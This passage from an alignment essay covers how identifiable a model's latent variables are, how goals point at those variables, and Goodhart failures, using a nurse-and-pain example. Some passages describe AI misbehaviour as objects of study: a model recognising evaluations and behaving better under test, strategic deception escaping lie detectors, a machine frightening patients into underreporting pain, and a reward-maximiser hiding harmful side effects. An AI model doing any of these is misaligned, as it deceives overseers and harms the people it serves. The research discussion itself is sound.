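Reward functions that the data can't separate then lead to the same result, so it doesn't matter which of them the machine learns.

A goal can pass this test and still be wrong. "Reduce complaints" is an example, and it passes because complaints are observed, so every equivalent model makes the same predictions about them. The test excludes only goals whose meaning depends on an arbitrary choice of model. A goal that passes is also right only if the class contains a model with the nurse's concept of pain and the instruction is correct in that model.

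### Which goals survive on each rung

Suppose the data determine the latent variables only up to an invertible matrix. The goal "lower the first variable" is then ambiguous, because the first variable may be pain in one model and w₁ in another. "Lower the weighted sum that best predicts pain in these labelled patients" avoids this problem, provided there are enough labels to determine the weights. Least-squares regression finds different weights in each model, but they change with the variables so that each patient's sum is the same in every model. This may no longer hold if the regression also penalises large weights, as is common. The size of a weight depends on how the model scales its variables, so the penalty can lead to different sums in different models, unless the models differ only by a rotation.

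Linear ambiguity is also harmless for some kinds of prediction. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) proves that recovering latent variables up to a linear transformation and a constant shift is enough to predict the effects of untried interventions. The rest of the predictor can work just as well with the transformed variables as with the originals.

On the componentwise rung, the learned variable is a stretched version of pain. It ranks patients correctly from least to most pain, provided someone has checked which direction means more pain. But a threshold such as "keep pain below 3" has no fixed meaning, because nobody knows where 3 falls on the learned scale. A designer could instead set the limit by example, as in "no more pain than this patient has", which means the same on every scale.

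The stretching doesn't preserve trade-offs either. Suppose one treatment leaves a patient with 3 units of pain and no fatigue, and another leaves 2 units of each. A nurse who wants the lowest total prefers the first, because its total is 3 and the second's is 4. If the machine has learned the cubes of pain and fatigue, the totals are 27 and 16, so it chooses the second.

Even a goal about pain alone can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one treatment always leaves 2 units of pain, and another leaves either 0 or 3 with equal probability. The second has the lower average, 1.5. On the cubed scale, however, the averages are 8 for the first and 13.5 for the second, so the machine chooses the first. All increasing scales rank two treatments the same way only when one is at least as likely as the other to keep pain below every level. Real treatments nearly always have uncertain effects,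 so knowing the order of outcomes is often not enough.

Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reward learning from people's rankings. If people never make mistakes, their rankings reveal only the order of the outcomes. Surprisingly, people who make mistakes can reveal more. In the usual model of noisy choices, the probability of preferring the second of two outcomes is

exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)],

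where G₁ and G₂ are the values of the outcomes and β measures how reliable the person is. With β = 1, a nurse who picks the better outcome 73% of the time reveals a gap of 1 unit, and one who picks it 88% of the time reveals a gap of 2. This recovers the distances that error-free rankings leave out, but it relies on unlimited data and on people making mistakes in exactly this pattern.

Blockwise identification supports fewer goals. If a learner can separate the room from the patient, but not pain from fatigue, then "cool the room without changing the patient's condition" can be well defined. So can "bring this patient to exactly the same condition as that one". But if two treatments both miss the target, the learner can't tell which comes closer. When any invertible map is possible, such exact matches are almost the only goals that remain.

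### What a wrong pointer costs

Suppose a designer ties the goal to one rotated variable, and the machine lowers it by one unit with the least effort. Let the effort be k × (change in pain)² + (change in fatigue)², so that k = 1 means both are equally easy to change and k = 9 means that fatigue is much easier. The least-effort solutions are:

| Goal | Equal effort (k = 1) | Fatigue easier to change (k = 9) |
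|---|---|---|
| Lower pain by 1 | pain −1, fatigue unchanged | pain −1, fatigue unchanged |
| Lower w₁ = (pain + fatigue)/√2 by 1 | pain −0.71, fatigue −0.71 | pain −0.14, fatigue −1.27 |
| Lower w₂ = (pain − fatigue)/√2 by 1 | pain −0.71, fatigue +0.71 | pain −0.14, fatigue +1.27 |

The w₁ machine does some good even when it mostly ignores pain, but the w₂ machine exhausts the patient, and the easier fatigue is to control, the worse this gets. When k = 9, the patient who starts with 2 units of pain and 1 of fatigue ends up with 1.86 units of pain and 2.27 of fatigue. Complaints rise from 5 to about 6 and time in bed from 4 to 6.4, even though the machine's own measure improves by a full unit. If the machine can't affect pain at all, it raises fatigue by 1.41. If it is instructed to make w₂ as low as possible, it keeps raising fatigue.

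Past records don't reveal the difference, because w₁ and w₂ both have a correlation of 0.71 with pain. The damage depends on which actions are easy to take, which a correlation doesn't measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Abram Demski gives this law as the reason pointers have to be precise.

A pointer can also be adequate in one setting and fail in another. Suppose a drug leaves half of patients free of pain and the other half drowsy. The true reward is 2 for a pain-free patient and 0 for a drowsy one, so the drug is worth 1 on average. A learned reward function that swaps the two values gives the same average, so people's choices of treatment can't rule it out. If a new dose makes 90% of patients drowsy, the true average falls to 0.2 and the learned one rises to 1.8.

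Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for many kinds of data, some reward function fits perfectly in the old environment and gives arbitrary values to any actions whose effects have changed. The proof requires rewards to depend on the state an action leads to, as they do here. Data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity.

The same thing can happen when a machine gains new abilities. As long as nothing on the ward can frighten patients into underreporting their pain, pain and reported pain may rank every available treatment in the same order, and the goal can refer to either. The rankings differ once a machine can frighten patients in this way. A more capable machine may therefore need a more precise pointer, even if its designers know as much about its latent variables as before.

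### Planning without knowing the axes

Planning is a task for which linear recovery can be enough. As Klindt and colleagues proved, a rotation of the latent variables changes neither the best plan nor its cost if

cost(Rz, a) = cost(z, a)

for every state z, action a and rotation or reflection R. This holds for pain² + fatigue² but not for pain alone.

They tested this on the simulated two-joint arm, using 30 random pairs of start and goal images. The planner drew a straight line between the two images in the learned representation and found the stored image nearest to each point on the line. An encoder trained on random Gaussian movements gave paths statistically indistinguishable in cost from those planned with the true joint angles. An encoder trained on the movements of a goal-seeking controller gave paths with higher cost. Across all the encoders, cost fell as linear recovery improved.

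The distance to the goal stays the same in this experiment because the goal is an image, so the encoder rotates it along with the current state. If only the current state were rotated, the distance to a fixed goal would change. A nurse could likewise give the goal as a target record. For the patient with 2 units of pain and 1 of fatigue, a record with 1 unit of complaints and 2 of time in bed corresponds to no pain and the same fatigue. The patient is 2 units from this target in every rotated model, and a machine that brings the patient to it relieves the pain and leaves fatigue unchanged, without anyone having to find the pain variable.

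This works only if the models differ by a rotation. Suppose one treatment leaves the patient with 1 unit of pain and 1 of fatigue, and another leaves 0.8 and 0.2. The first is closer to the target, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.13 for the second. In a model whose latent variables are complaints and time in bed, the distances are 2.24 and 1.13, so the second looks closer. Measuring distance to the target also gives a unit of pain and a unit of fatigue equal weight, which the nurse may not intend.

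### Different tasks and different tests

Joshi and colleagues suggest matching the strength of identification to the task:

| Task | Weakest class they suggest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | Affine (a matrix and a shift) | A straight boundary stays straight |
| Steering | Blockwise | The concept may be spread over several dimensions |
| Editing a model's knowledge | Elementwise (componentwise) | The edit has to change individual elements |

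They offer this as a starting point and leave open which classes are enough in practice. Steering seems to need more identification than the table suggests, because knowing the block doesn't tell a designer how to lower pain alone. They also rank elementwise identification above the others, which is correct if the variables' order and scale are the only unknowns. But if each variable can also be stretched unevenly, a straight boundary such as pain + fatigue = 3 can become a curve.

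The table and their comparison with a magnet and an iron filing rest on the same view, that what people can identify depends on how they can interact with a model. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, also judge representations by their use. They treat learned variables as measurements of the true ones, ask which causal questions those measurements can support, and propose a score based on statistical tests. They tried the score on simulations and on video from an ecological study.

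In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that researchers should wait for guarantees about internal variables. They recommend picking a concrete proxy task on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal, then trying the simplest methods first. This advice comes partly from their work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. They learned little about whether the features were useful from better reconstruction scores, and more from testing the features on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

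Their main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The result was useful even though no one had proved that the vector stood for one concept. But if the vector also affected the model's general caution, the edit itself could have caused some of the 8%, and finding out would require further tests.

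Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the real task. They regard this as equivalent to requiring identifiability. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.

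Skalse and colleagues call the proxy task f and the real task g, and the question is whether everything that passes f also gets g right. Joshi and colleagues have the better argument about what a successful test proves. The pragmatists can answer that an identifiability theorem proves nothing about a real network until someone has checked its assumptions, which is often harder than running another test. In the ward example, the most useful test would include patients who are in pain but too frightened to complain, and choosing that test requires knowing the rival explanations. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that fully understanding a network's mechanisms helps most when rival hypotheses are hard to tell apart.

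### Whose model the goal should use

All of this assumes that designers should look for the nurse's concept in the machine's model. Demski questioned this in reply to Wentworth's post on the pointers problem. An AI system could translate a person's goals perfectly into its own model and still make plans the person has good reason to reject because, in Demski's example, the system believes the moon is made of blue cheese. Demski would rather have the AI use the person's beliefs along with their goals. If the AI's own model deserves trust, this loses nothing, because reasoning from the person's starting beliefs would lead to trusting that model too.

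Demski proposed using the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, to answer the objection that the beliefs they happen to hold are often bad. An earlier version of the idea had met strong resistance. A nurse can believe that a specialist judges pain better than nurses do, and could come to believe the same of a machine. The machine's estimates would then have to track pain as the nurse understands it, not just match the nurse's own estimates, which a machine could do by deceiving the nurse. Demski would treat values that refer to unreal things, such as ghosts, in a similar way. People have often had to revise such values, and the AI should learn how they think those revisions ought to go.

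Wentworth agreed that the best solution requires this philosophical work, but thought that a general method for finding correspondences probably exists. Where no correspondence exists, as with ghosts, the method should report an error instead of returning a wrong answer. He expected such errors to be rare if different minds tend to form the same concepts, as his work on natural latents suggests. He conceded that there is no obviously correct way to handle these errors, and Demski's proposal would matter most in those cases.

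Comparing rankings across models is one way to produce such error reports. Suppose a designer has narrowed the pointer down to three candidates: pain, w₁ and w₂. A selective painkiller lowers all three, so the machine can go ahead. A drug that only causes fatigue leaves pain unchanged, raises w₁ and lowers w₂, so the machine should stop and ask. This method needs a short list of candidates that includes the right one. If every rotation were still possible, no treatment would lower all the candidates, because one rotation turns pain into minus pain.

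### Whether a word refers to one variable

The nurse's concept may not be a single variable either. Demski discusses depression, which people often treat as one hidden condition, though many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An accurate AI might model each problem and the links between them, with no variable for depression. People would still want its help with depression, and convincing them that they were cured would not count. The AI could work with some function of the separate problems, but the word "depression" doesn't settle how to weigh better sleep against less hopelessness. More data about the AI's internal variables wouldn't settle it either, because the human concept itself leaves the weighting open.

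The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that even simple words have this kind of indeterminacy. In his example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and both translations fit everything the speaker does if the linguist adjusts the rest of the translation to match. Joshi and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. In their example, "cold" could refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical.

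Wentworth and Lorell answer Quine by pointing to how quickly children learn words, which is a strong argument. If each example settles one yes-or-no question, five examples can single out one meaning from at most 32. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 objects into those a word covers and those it doesn't. Children and adults must therefore start from much the same short list of meanings, or they would not end up using words in the same way.

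This shows that people agree about ordinary cases, but Quine's alternative translations fit those cases too, since wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached rabbit parts. That ambiguity is harmless for a goal, because nobody can feed a rabbit without feeding its parts, and the two translations rank every action in the same order. The difference between "pain" and "what patients say about their pain" does matter for a goal, because frightening a patient can change what they say without changing their pain. Children's success with words is also weaker evidence about machines, which don't share the brains and early experiences that might explain it.

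Machines trained on human language use most words much as people do. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that this would solve the problem, because a designer could pick out the right variables by describing them in English. Wentworth replied that a machine can understand a request without having it as a goal. Suppose training has taught a machine to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator. The machine may understand exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design whose side effects the person won't notice until after pressing the button.
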